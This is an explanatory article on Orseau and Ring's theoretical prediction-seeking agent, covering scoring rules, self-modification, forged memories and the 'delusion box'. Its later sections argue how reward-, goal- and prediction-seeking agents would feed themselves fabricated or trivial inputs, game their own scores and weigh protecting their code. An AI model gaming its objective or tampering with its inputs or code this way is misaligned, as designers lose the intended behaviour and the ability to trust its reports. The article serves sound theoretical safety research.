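# Prediction-seeking agents and self-modification: would an agent that values accurate prediction blind itself or stop learning?

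## What a prediction-seeking agent is

A prediction-seeking agent is a theoretical agent whose only goal is to predict its own inputs correctly. It has no task to carry out and no reward to collect. Each correct prediction is worth one point, and the agent acts so as to score as many points as it can. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described it in 2011 in a pair of papers, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* and *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which ask what very intelligent agents would do once they could tamper with their own inputs and their own code. (Orseau is the first author of the former and Ring of the latter, so "Orseau and Ring" and "Ring and Orseau" are different papers.)

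The goal of predicting accurately is harmless in a system that can only observe. A weather forecaster who can't influence the weather can improve her record only by understanding it better. If she could control the weather, she could also improve her record by making every day the same. An agent that can act has some control over what it predicts, which raises the question of whether it would blind itself, stop learning, or damage its own ability to predict. The answer depends on the details of the definition, so the definition comes first.

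### The loop, the history and the prior

Ring and Orseau based their agent on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that seeks reward in an environment it does not know beforehand. At each step, the agent outputs an action, then the environment returns an observation, and nothing else passes between them. The history, written h, is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, and |h| is its length. Adding an action a and then an observation o to the end of h gives the history hao.

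The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computer program that could be that environment. A program is consistent with the history if, given the agent's past actions, it would have printed exactly the observations the agent received. Each program q starts with a weight ρ(q), the agent's prior belief that q is the true environment. The probability of a history is the total weight of the programs consistent with it. After history h and action a, the probability that the next observation is o, written ρ(o | ha), is the fraction of that total weight belonging to programs that would print o next.

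In this framework, learning consists only of eliminating programs that the history contradicts, so the agent has no separate learning module to switch off. As long as its code is intact, it keeps learning unless it stops receiving informative input.

The usual choice of weights is the universal prior, which covers all computable environments and gives a program of length n bits a weight of 2 to the power −n. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) traces this prior to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data and to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Predicting with this prior and updating on what happens is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964.

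Solomonoff induction makes few mistakes in simple worlds. Suppose the predictor always picks the most probable next observation. When it is wrong, the programs that predicted the actual observation held at most half the remaining weight, so each mistake eliminates at least half of that weight. The true program is never eliminated. If it is 100 bits long, its weight is 2 to the power −100, so the remaining weight can halve at most 100 times before only the true program is left. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes, however long it runs. Ring and Orseau apply the same reasoning to the prediction-seeking agent, whose number of errors grows with the length of the program that describes the world. For a world as complex as ours, the limit is finite but enormous, so the agent has much to gain from a world that is easier to predict.

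This agent is an idealisation. Vitanyi, Legg and Hutter (2007) say the main drawback of Solomonoff's prior is that it is not computable, so any real system can only approximate it. Ring and Orseau deliberately use an incomputable agent because only such an agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and they want to know what that strategy leads to.

### How the agent values an action

Three equations in Ring and Orseau determine the agent's behaviour. The agent is deciding at step t = |h| + 1, where h is the actual history.

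(1) aₜ = argmaxₐ vₜ(ha)

(2) vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) vₜ(hao)

(3) vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

In Equation 1, the agent takes the action with the highest value. Equation 2 defines the value of an action as an average over the observations that might follow, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. Equation 3 defines the value of a history, including the new observation, as the sum of two terms. The first is the history's utility, u(h), a number between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight w for how much this future step counts in the present decision. The second is the value of the best next action. Equations 2 and 3 are defined in terms of each other, so the calculation runs forward through possible futures until the weights reach zero.

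In Equation 3, the agent chooses the best next action after the imagined observation has arrived. The value of looking now therefore includes any gain from the better choices or predictions it would allow later.

The rule w is the horizon. For the prediction-seeking agent, w(t, k) is 1 if k − t ≤ m and 0 otherwise, where m is a constant, so the current step and the next m steps count fully and later ones don't count at all. This window moves forward with each step, so the agent never acts as though the end were near. Much of the literature instead uses weights that shrink by a constant factor γ at each step. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) does this, and defines an effective horizon as the number of steps beyond which everything still to come adds less than some small amount η. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.01 and a score of at most 1 per step, the effective horizon is 459 steps. The arguments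 about prediction-seeking often depend on the length of the horizon, but rarely on whether the weights cut off sharply or fade gradually.

In equation 2, the probabilities of the possible observations can add up to less than one because some programs eventually stop printing. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe two ways to interpret the missing probability, either as a real chance that the interaction ends, sometimes called a chance of death, or as ignorance about what comes next. In the 2011 recursion, the missing probability adds nothing to the sum. An agent that counts correct predictions therefore treats a program that stops printing as a score of zero from then on, which is the worst possible outcome for it.

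### The exact definition

Ring and Orseau make the agent prediction-seeking through its utility function u, which is 1 if the agent correctly predicts its next input and 0 otherwise. The agent predicts the observation that is most probable under ρ. With the horizon above, the value of an action is the expected number of correct predictions over the current step and the next m steps.

Their notation does not make entirely clear whether the agent predicts before or after it picks its action. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, settles this by restating the prediction as the o with the highest ρ(o | ha), where a is the action the agent takes after h. The agent therefore chooses an action first and then predicts what it will observe given that action. Taken literally, Hibbard's u(h) depends on an observation that h does not yet contain. The simplest fix is to credit the point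 to the longer history hao, which includes the observation. This changes only how the points are recorded.

A fixed rule computes the prediction from the history, and the agent cannot alter or withhold it. The agent chooses only a, its action in the world, so its choices can raise its score only by steering it towards observations that the rule will predict correctly.

For each of their agents, Ring and Orseau also consider a variant that knows the true environment, which they define by replacing ρ with that environment in equation 2. Oddly, the prediction-seeking variant still uses ρ to make its predictions. If they had replaced ρ there too, the informed agent would predict perfectly in a deterministic world whatever it did, so it would have no reason to prefer one action over another. As defined, the informed agent knows in advance where its own predictor will go wrong and avoids those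 situations.

### Three steps by hand

Suppose an agent faces a button and a lamp and has two actions, wait and press. It observes 0 when the lamp is dark and 1 when it is lit. The agent considers only two programs that could describe its world. In the dead world, the lamp stays dark whatever the agent does. In the wired world, the lamp is lit when the agent presses and dark when it waits. If the dead world's program is one bit shorter, it gets twice the weight, so the dead world has weight 2/3 and the wired world 1/3.

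Let the horizon cover three steps (m = 2). If the agent waits, both programs print 0, the prediction is 0, and it is certain to be right. If it presses, the more probable observation is still 0, and the prediction is right with probability 2/3. One press also settles the matter, because whichever lamp state follows rules out one of the programs, and every later prediction is then correct. Working backwards from the last step, for an agent that has not pressed yet:

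| Steps left | Expected hits if it waits now | Expected hits if it presses now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2/3 + 1 = 5/3 |
| 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2/3 + 2 = 8/3 |

At step 1 the agent compares 3 with 8/3 and waits. It predicts 0, sees 0 and scores a point. Both programs predicted 0, so the weights stay at 2/3 and 1/3. The horizon moves forward with each step, so the agent faces the same figures at steps 2 and 3 and waits both times. It has a perfect score but knows no more about the button than at the start. A longer horizon would not change this, since waiting already earns every available point.

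Suppose instead that when the agent waits, the lamp flickers at random in both worlds and is lit half the time. The programs here are deterministic, but, as Hibbard notes, a spread of weight over many deterministic programs can stand in for a random world. Waiting is now worth half a point a step. Pressing first is still worth 8/3, while waiting first and then pressing is worth 1/2 + 5/3, or 13/6. The agent therefore presses at once, finds out which world it is in, and keeps pressing, because it can now predict what it will see only when it presses.

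Both versions had the same utility function. The agent investigates only when ignorance would lower its score and it has no easier way to prevent the loss.

### The other agents, and what the two papers asked

Orseau and Ring did not study the prediction-seeking agent by itself. They compared it with three others that run on the same recursion and differ only in utility and horizon:

- The reward-seeking agent, which they call the reinforcement-learning agent and of which AIXI is a special case, takes as its utility a reward signal that arrives as part of each observation.
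- The goal-seeking agent scores 1 at the moment when its observations show that it has reached a set goal, which can happen only once, and it prefers to get there soon.
- The knowledge-seeking agent values observations that rule out possible environments, so it prefers histories that it considered improbable.

In the companion paper, "Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents", Orseau and Ring gave the environment read-only access to the agent's code and asked whether any of these agents would choose to modify itself to its own detriment. They tested this with the Simpleton Gambit, which offers the agent very high utility if it turns itself into a trivial program. In "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents", they first gave an agent with unalterable code a "delusion box", a device for replacing its own observations, and asked which agents would use it. They then let the environment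 both read and write the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal, and asked what each agent would do to stay intact.

Ring and Orseau present most of their answers as "statements" backed by "arguments" and offer proofs only where they can. Hibbard, who proposes a remedy for the self-delusion they worry about, says the arguments about the delusion box are formal in style but are not complete proofs. The recursion itself has stronger mathematical support. Wyeth and Hutter have since proved that an optimal policy exists for a broad class of utility functions over histories. They think Orseau's own framework hinted at this class but did not develop it rigorously.

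### Seeking accuracy and being trained for it

Many systems predict, but few are prediction-seeking in this sense. Solomonoff induction is the clearest example of one that is not. It receives a sequence and forecasts the next symbol, but its forecasts don't affect how the sequence continues. Hutter's lecture slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, build an agent that acts by combining universal induction, which handles prediction in an unknown world, with decision theory, which handles choice in a known one. Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates such agents, calls AIXI the "active" generalisation of Solomonoff induction. A prediction-seeking agent needs both parts, with the decision part choosing actions to raise the prediction part's score. Without the decision part, it is only a forecaster and cannot make its inputs easier to predict, however good its forecasts become.

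Language models are where people most easily confuse being trained to predict well with wanting to predict well. Next-token prediction is now the main method of pre-training for frontier AI systems, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, though reinforcement learning still plays an important role. In pre-training, a model reads existing text and assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to improve the score. Because the text already exists, the model's outputs don't change what comes next, so in this kind of training the model neither practises steering towards text that is easy to predict nor gets rewarded for it. Pre-training selects for good forecasts, but it is a further claim that the resulting model wants good forecasts and would act to get them.

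*A case for LLMs as self predictors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes seeing language models as seeking to minimise prediction error. On this view, the tokens they output, and whatever those tokens set off, are actions that close a loop with the environment. A deployed model does read its own earlier output as input, which gives it an opportunity to make its later inputs more predictable. But it counts as prediction-seeking only if it chooses some outputs because they have that effect, and the quality of its forecasts is not evidence for or against this. Better evidence would be a model that gives up something else it was trained to do in exchange for more predictable input.

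### Three questions to keep apart

People who ask whether a prediction-seeking agent would "disable itself" may have any of three things in mind:

1. Does the agent make its inputs trivial, so that it sees a constant or an easily guessed stream?
2. Does it stop learning about the world?
3. Does it damage its own predictor, the part of its code that turns a history into a forecast?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean answering yes to the others. The agent in front of the dark lamp stopped learning about the button, but it replaced none of its observations, and its predictor worked as well at the end as at the beginning. It only chose the action under which its ignorance caused no prediction errors. An agent that feeds itself a constant signal makes its inputs trivial and will learn nothing more about the world behind the signal, but its predictor may be intact and ready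 to start learning again when the signal stops.

Ring and Orseau describe a conflict between predicting accurately and keeping the predictor intact. An agent that has replaced its inputs with predictable ones cannot see threats to its code. To survive longer, it must gather information about the world, which means making prediction errors. They call this the agent's "cruel dilemma". An agent faces this dilemma only if it has an interest in keeping its predictor.

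Damage to the predictor is also the hardest of the three to judge from the current definition. The utility function gives the agent a point when it "correctly predicts" its next input. If the code cannot change, this can only refer to one predictor. After the code changes, it could refer to either the agent's original prediction rule or its current one. A ruined predictor may lower the agent's utility greatly or not at all, depending on which rule's predictions are scored.

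## Deciding what counts as an accurate prediction

The definition of Ring and Orseau's agent leaves three decisions to the designer: how to score a forecast against an outcome, whose forecast to score once the agent's code can change, and which record of the past to use if something can tamper with the agent's memory. Two agents that both "value accuracy" can behave very differently depending on these decisions.

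### Hits, bits and baselines

The simplest scoring rule is the hit count used so far, which gives one point for each correct prediction. It suits an agent that names a single most probable observation, but it ignores confidence. A forecaster who gives heads a 51% chance always gets the same score as one who gives it 99%, because both predict heads.

The log score, which does take account of confidence, is the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. In base 2, where the unit is the bit, an outcome the predictor thought certain scores 0, one it gave a probability of 1/2 scores −1, and one it gave 1/4 scores −2. The score is never above zero, which also affects whether an agent gains by continuing to exist.

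Suppose a forecaster believes a coin lands heads 70% of the time and announces a probability p for heads. Her expected log score is 0.7 log₂ p + 0.3 log₂ (1 − p). This is highest where 0.7/p equals 0.3/(1 − p), which happens only at p = 0.7. So she does best by announcing what she believes. The table compares the log score with the hit count and a "linear" score, which equals the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

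| Announced chance of heads | Expected hits | Expected log score (bits) | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.70 | −0.91 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.88 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.70 | −1.10 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.70 | −2.00 | 0.70 |

A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast has an expected score at least as high as any other forecast's, and strictly proper if its expected score is higher than every other's. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class the log score as strictly proper and the hit count, which they call the zero-one score, as proper but not strictly so. The linear score is improper despite looking reasonable, because forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the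 meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and in 1950 he proposed scoring forecasts by their squared error.

A designer who insists on a strictly proper scoring rule still has to choose which one, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose it rains on one day in a hundred, and one forecaster always gives rain a 0% chance while another always gives it 20%. The first does better under Brier's rule, with an average squared error of 0.01 against 0.046. The first does worse under the log score, because its total falls to minus infinity on the first wet day. Solomonoff induction avoids this because it never gives zero probability to anything a computable world could produce. But the log score still has no lower limit, so a designer who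 wants to use it in Ring and Orseau's framework, where utilities lie between 0 and 1, must cap it or change the framework.

The log score fits the mathematics of the universal prior very well. The logarithms of successive probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. That probability is never lower than the true program's starting weight, so in a world with a 100-bit program the predictor's total loss can't exceed 100 bits, which matches the earlier limit of 100 mistakes. The sum also means that, over its window of steps, a prediction-seeking agent with this score maximises the expected logarithm of the probability of the history it ends up with, while the knowledge-seeking agent minimises the expected probability of that history. Ring and Orseau call the two agents opposites "in many ways", and under the log score they are nearly exact opposites.

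The way accuracy is scored also affects how much an agent will do to learn. Suppose an instrument reads the coin before each flip and reports, equally often, that the chance of heads this time is 60% or 80%. Heads is the better guess either way, so an agent that counts hits would not give up even one hit to install the instrument. Under the log score, the instrument improves the agent's predictions by an average of about 0.035 bits per flip, or 3.5 bits over a hundred flips, so an agent with a long enough horizon would accept a lower score at first to install it. An agent that counts hits can therefore stop seeking information while it still has much to learn.

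Propriety, however, concerns only what a forecaster should announce about a given event, not which events an agent should bring about. An agent that knows the coin's bias gets about 70 hits and −88 bits on a hundred flips, but 100 hits and 0 bits on an equally long stream that it knows to be constant. Switching to another proper rule would not remove this advantage. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, for every proper rule satisfying a mild regularity condition, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the outcome probabilities. Such a function is highest at an extreme point, which here means a case where one outcome is certain. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that an agent that wanted to predict all possible futures might jump into a trap where it would observe the same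 thing whatever it did, and it would then have "converged to optimal prediction".

Weather forecasters have a related problem. Some places have steadier weather than others, so a raw score mixes the forecaster's ability with the ease of the task. Gneiting and Raftery describe the usual remedy, the skill score:

skill = (forecaster's score − reference score) / (ideal score − reference score)

The reference is usually climatology, a forecast based on the historical record for that place and date. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who only matches the reference gets 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. Subtracting the reference score without dividing avoids this, because the forecaster's announcements can't change the reference score.

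An action-choosing agent's incentives depend on what information the baseline uses. The table compares three streams of 100 observations, each from a source that the agent's predictor has already learned. The base-rate baseline uses how often each symbol occurs in the stream but ignores the order, and the uniform baseline gives both symbols a probability of 50%.

| | Coin, 70% heads | Constant stream | Alternating heads and tails |
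|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | about 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Log score (bits) | about −88 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain over base-rate baseline (bits) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gain over uniform baseline (bits) | about 12 | 100 | 100 |

Against the uniform baseline, the constant stream scores far higher than the coin. Against the base-rate baseline, both gain nothing, so the agent has no reason to prefer the constant stream. But the alternating stream, which is just as trivial, still gains the full 100 bits because the base-rate baseline uses only the frequency of each symbol and ignores their order. An agent that controls its inputs would therefore feed itself alternating symbols. A fixed baseline changes which trivial stream scores highest, and removes the incentive only for streams that the baseline already predicts as well as the agent does.

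Waghmare and Ziegel treat two rules as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the outcome, since a forecaster should announce the same forecast under both. Subtracting a baseline is a change of this kind. But an agent that can influence the outcome may do best by taking opposite actions under the two rules. The theory of proper scoring also assumes that announcing a forecast doesn't affect the event, but a forum post, *Predictors as Agents*, argues that systems trained purely for prediction can come to behave like agents in realistic settings.

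### Whose prediction to score

The agent normally uses the prior ρ both to plan and to make the predictions that earn points. The exception is Ring and Orseau's fully informed agent, which plans with the true environment but still predicts with ρ.

In the button and lamp example, suppose the informed agent knows that the button works, while ρ still gives the dead world twice the weight of the wired one. The agent knows that the lamp would light if it pressed and that ρ would predict darkness. Its first press would certainly be a miss, so it waits and collects three points. If it foresaw that ρ would be wrong on all three waits, it would press at once. That press would be a miss, but it would eliminate the dead world from ρ, and the agent would then score two hits. The agent would learn nothing from the press and would make it only to correct the predictor used to score it.

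Once the agent's code can change, the designer has to choose between the fixed predictor, which is the agent's original rule, and the current predictor, which is the rule in its code when the score is computed.

A fixed predictor can still learn, because its unchanging rule takes the whole history as input, so its forecasts improve as the history grows. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, similarly distinguish learning from self-modification in how an agent acts. A standard learning algorithm such as Q-learning changes what it does in a given state as it gains experience, but they don't count this as self-modification, because a single rule from histories to actions determines what it does throughout.

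Ring and Orseau appear to have had the fixed predictor in mind. When they consider a prediction-seeking agent whose code turns into a simpleton, a trivial program that always acts in the same way, they say that its prediction error would be high. A simpleton makes no predictions, so the errors can only belong to the original rule. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) is more explicit. It defines the utility as 1 if the latest observation is the one that ρ made most probable, given the earlier observations and all the actions, and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't mention the agent's code. It also credits the point to the history that includes the observation, which removes the timing ambiguity in the 2011 version.

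The two judges treat damage and improvement differently. Suppose an agent watching the 70% coin swaps its predictor for one that always predicts tails. The current predictor then gets about 30 hits in a hundred flips. The fixed predictor, applied to the same history, still gets about 70, so by that measure the swap lowers the agent's score only if it also leads to worse actions. Now suppose the original predictor missed the pattern in an alternating stream and was right half the time, and the agent replaces it with one that detects the pattern. In a hundred predictions, the current predictor scores 100 and the fixed one still scores 50.

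The second case is the best argument for scoring the current predictor. Most people would say that the upgraded agent predicts better, and a real system may well start with a bad predictor. Under the fixed judge, such a system gets no direct credit for improving its predictor and is instead rewarded for seeking out whatever the bad predictor happens to get right. This objection is much weaker for the ideal agent, because its original rule already considers every computable world.

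However, an agent scored by the fixed predictor can't gain by changing its own standard of accuracy. Everitt and colleagues proved two results about agents that can rewrite themselves. If an agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that time, its best choice is to adopt one that gives every outcome the maximum score. If it instead uses its present utility function, and foresees how changes to itself will affect its later actions, it makes only harmless changes. The second proof assumes that utility does not depend on the modifications themselves. A score from the fixed predictor meets that condition, but a score from the current predictor doesn't, because rewriting the code can change the score even when every action and observation stays the same.

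So the theorem does not protect an agent scored by its current predictor. That agent is still harder to corrupt than one that can give itself a perfect score, because its new predictor has to match the observations that actually arrive. Whether it would replace a good predictor with a crude one depends on how much it controls those observations.

### Which history to score

Both judges compute their score from the history. In the 2011 papers, the agent remembers every action and observation correctly. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring drop this assumption and let the environment rewrite the agent's memory, but not its code. At each step the environment gives the agent an entire history, which may be false, and the agent acts on it.

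An agent can catch some forgeries by working out what it would have done at each point in the recorded past and comparing this with the recorded actions. Any mismatch proves the record is false. But Orseau and Ring also prove that the number of alterations this check misses can grow in proportion to time. Their environment lets the record grow for a while, cuts off the most recent stretch, changes the last remaining observation, and starts again. Every remaining action is one the agent would have taken, so the check never finds a mismatch.

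A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that this is not enough for the prediction-seeking agent. They imagine one world that always shows 0 and another that always shows 1. After a limited number of errors in either world, the agent predicts perfectly and its behaviour becomes computable, so a suitable environment can compute what the agent would have done in both. From then on, the environment switches the agent's memory at every step between full records of a life in each world. Each record has the right length and contains the actions the agent would have taken in that world.

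When the agent remembers only 0s, it predicts 0, and the environment then gives it a record of all 1s, including the latest observation. The agent gets its point because the new record would lead anyone to expect that observation, even though the agent had predicted the opposite. The same thing happens at every switch, so from the first switch onwards the agent has a perfect score while every prediction it makes is false.

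The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool. Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can keep predicting its actions, so none can forge its record more than a finite number of times without being caught. They have not yet ruled out forgeries made by systematically transforming the genuine record.

How much an agent could gain from false records depends on how the designer adds up the score. In the 2011 recursion, each future step earns its own point, and points from past steps don't affect the agent's decision. Rewriting old entries therefore adds no points directly. It can even lower later scores, because an agent whose memory shows only 1s will mispredict the next real 0. To gain, the agent needs the new entries to be false too, or the old ones changed so that the coming observations look expected. If the designer instead scored the whole stored history at once, the agent could get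 a perfect score with a single rewrite, however many errors it had made.

The stored record is practical because the agent can read it. A running tally of correct predictions, updated with each prediction, would prevent later recalculation, but it would be stored in the same vulnerable memory. The designer could also define utility by what really happened. That comes closest to what people mean by accuracy, but the agent would then have to estimate its own past as well as its future.

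Orseau and Ring show how difficult it is for an agent to judge what sort of world it is in when it knows its memory may be false. The agent doesn't know how many time steps have passed. It has to estimate how likely each possible world was to produce its present memory, which depends on what it did earlier, which depends on what it remembered then, and so on without end. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by averaging over all the action sequences the agent might have taken, and they suspect that there is no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities. In their equations for this agent, utility still depends only on the memory state, so the agent may know that a record is forged and still prefer a future in which the forged record shows a good score.

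Comparing recorded actions with the ones the agent would have chosen also requires that its code has not changed. Orseau and Ring leave open what happens if the environment can rewrite the code as well, but they note that the agent could then no longer use this check. A recorded action that the agent would not have chosen might be forged, or an earlier version of the agent might have chosen it.

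## If the agent can control its own inputs

Suppose the agent can also control its own observations, but nothing can tamper with its code or memory. It then makes no difference whether the designer scores the fixed or the current predictor. Ring and Orseau began with this case because they expected capable agents to find shortcuts. For example, a designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, but the robot will soon discover that driving in circles earns the full reward. Any agent in the real world has a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including what its sensors receive. Ring and Orseau thought an intelligent agent would probably use that control to get high utility in a way its designers never intended.

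### The delusion box

They modelled all such shortcuts with one imaginary device, the delusion box, which lets an agent change its observations before they arrive. The environment now has two parts: an inner environment, which is the world in the ordinary sense, and the box, which sits between that world and the agent. Each action also has two parts, written ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where d is a program for the box and aᵉ is what the agent does in the world. A single step goes like this:

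1. The agent sends out ⟨d, aᵉ⟩.
2. The inner environment receives aᵉ and produces an observation oᵉ.
3. The box runs the program d on oᵉ and gets a result, o.
4. The agent receives o and adds it to the history. It never receives oᵉ, unless d happens to leave it unchanged.

At first the box runs a program that passes everything on unchanged. The inner environment cannot read d, so it cannot react to what the agent does with the box.

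Suppose the inner environment is a lamp that flickers at random and over four steps is dark, lit, lit and dark, or 0 1 1 0. What the agent observes depends on the program it sends:

| Program | The agent observes | Does it learn about the lamp? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the observation on | 0 1 1 0 | Yes |
| Swap 0 and 1 | 1 0 0 1 | Yes, because it can reverse the swap |
| Always output 0 | 0 0 0 0 | No |
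| Output 0 and 1 in turn | 0 1 0 1 | No |

The agent makes its prediction after choosing the whole action, including the program. If it sends "always output 0" and the box exists, it will predict 0 and be right. With either of the first two programs, it has to guess about the lamp and is right only half the time.

The agent has to learn from experience that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume it has already explored enough that its estimate of the probability that a box exists, P(DB), is as high as their arguments require.

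### How many errors a world can cost

Ring and Orseau claim in Statement 3 that the prediction-seeking agent will use the delusion box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) briefly explains that the box's output is more predictable than the environment's. Ring and Orseau's own argument is longer and depends on a limit to how many errors a predictor can make in a given world.

Hutter gives a short proof of this limit in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. The proof uses the halving described earlier. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the remaining weight because the predictor chose the most probable observation, so any other observation had a probability of at most 1/2.

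After E errors, the remaining weight is at most 2 to the power −E, and it still includes the true program's starting weight p. Therefore p is at most 2 to the power −E, which means

E ≤ −log₂ p.

Correct predictions can also rule out programs, which can only reduce the number of errors still possible. Hutter's proof is about a predictor that does not act, but it also works for one that does, because each program outputs exactly one sequence of observations for any given sequence of actions.

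Hutter also shows that no smaller limit on errors would hold in general. Take eight equally weighted worlds that each begin with a different sequence of three 0s and 1s. The predictor has no basis for any of its first three guesses. In one world it gets all three wrong, which is exactly the limit for a weight of 1/8. Averaged over the eight worlds, it gets half of these guesses wrong. With the universal prior, errors on this scale are normal when learning a complex world. According to *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006), a counting argument shows that for most worlds a predictor must make a number of errors of the same order as the length of the shortest program that describes the world.

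### The argument for Statement 3

The argument compares the true world, which contains a box, with the set of all possible worlds that contain one.

1. The true world is only one member of the set, so it has less weight than the set as a whole.
2. By the limit on errors, the agent therefore needs fewer errors to become convinced that it has a box than to work out exactly which world it is in.
3. Once worlds with a box hold more than half the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence.
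4. This sequence replaces the observations from the inner environment, which might have caused errors.

Suppose the true world has a weight of 2 to the power −1000, and all the worlds with a box have a combined weight of 2 to the power −20. The agent then makes at most 1,000 errors in learning the world and at most 20 in learning that there is a box. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that watches the world is guaranteed at least 9,000 correct predictions, and one that uses the box at least 9,980.

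These are worst cases, but the agent decides by how many errors it expects. If learning the world amounts to answering 1,000 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, the agent expects about 500 errors, which is still far more than the 20 it risks with the box.

Step 2 has a gap because it applies a limit for one program to a whole set of programs. Observations never rule out the true program, but they can rule out members of the set. While the agent watches the inner environment, the worlds with a box disagree about what that environment will do next, so each observation rules some of them out. The set therefore loses weight too, and the agent could make far more than 20 errors before the set held most of the remaining weight.

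The limit of 20 does hold if the agent runs a constant program from the start. If all the boxes in the set read the agent's actions in the same way, every world with a box then prints the same symbol, so none of them is ruled out. Once these worlds hold more than half the weight, the agent predicts the constant symbol and is right every time. So the argument works for an agent that finds out about the box by trying it.

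### Whether the gain runs out

The limit on errors makes it possible to calculate how many points the box is worth, though Ring and Orseau do not. The number depends on whether the inner environment is deterministic or noisy.

In a deterministic, computable world, the agent would eventually learn to predict everything without the box. With the weights above, the box can prevent at most 1,000 errors, however long the agent runs.

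In a noisy world, the errors never stop. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a dealer with two dice whose faces are black or white. One die has four black faces and the other has two, and the dealer picks a die for each throw by a fixed rule. Even a predictor that knows the rule will guess the colour wrong a third of the time. The table compares the two kinds of world with a constant stream from the box:

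| Steps | Most errors in the deterministic world | Expected errors with the dice, knowing the rule | Most errors with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 33 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,333 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 333,333 | 20 |

A predictor that has to learn the dealer's rule makes some extra errors, but Hutter proves that these grow no faster than the square root of the errors caused by chance. If the rule has a weight of 2^−1000, his bound is about 31,100 extra errors in a million throws. Over a long run, nearly all the benefit of the box therefore comes from removing noise that learning could not have removed.

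Strictly speaking, Ring and Orseau's framework has no noisy worlds, because it assumes that the environment is a computable program. A program can reproduce any finite run of coin flips by storing the results, but each flip makes it about one bit longer. Each extra bit halves the program's weight and raises the limit on errors by one. The two accounts therefore agree over any finite period.

Whether a world is noisy also depends on the predictor. A short program can generate a stream that looks like coin flips to anyone who does not know the program. The ideal agent considers every program, so it would find this one after a limited number of errors. A real system may never find it and would then keep being wrong about half the time. For that system the world is noisy, and the benefit of the box keeps growing. Hibbard points out that the arguments about the box do not depend on how the agent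 calculates its probabilities, and says they still apply if the agent replaces its mixture of programs with the single stochastic program that best explains its history.

Even a limited gain is enough to keep the agent using the box. While it does so, it learns nothing more about the inner environment, so it would still make the errors it is avoiding if it stopped. If it would have made 500 errors at the start, it would still make 500 after a million steps. Each time it decides whether to stop using the box, it chooses between a nearly perfect score and a period of mistakes that at best leads to another nearly perfect score. It also gains nothing by learning the world first and using the box later.

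The limit does affect how much the agent would give up for the box. In the deterministic world, it would never sacrifice more than 1,000 hits to get the box. With the dice and a long enough horizon, it would sacrifice almost any fixed number of hits, because the box gains it one hit every three throws.

It also matters when the agent discovers the box. An agent that has already learned its deterministic world gains almost nothing from using the box, and it can learn that world long before it reaches the limit on errors. In an example from Hutter's 2007 paper, every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The limit is then about a million errors, but after seeing the picture once, the predictor makes only a few more. If the world is simple or repetitive enough, the exploration that Ring and Orseau rely on to reveal the box could therefore also remove much of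 the reason for using it.

### How sure the agent must be

For the other agents that use the box, Ring and Orseau work out how confident each must be that the box exists. Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use it. Let P be the probability that there is a box, and let r be the average reward per step that the agent would get by leaving the box alone. If there is a box, the agent can program it to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Using it is therefore worth at least P per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent gets the maximum reward in every world without a box. Using the box is better when

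P > Pr + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time P passes 2/3. With r = 0.9, that figure rises to 10/11, or about 91%, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain.

Statement 2 is the same claim for the goal-seeking agent, whose utility halves with every step it takes to reach its goal. The box can show it the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If that sequence takes 3 steps and reaching the goal in the world takes 10, the agent uses the box once P is above 2^−7, or less than 1%.

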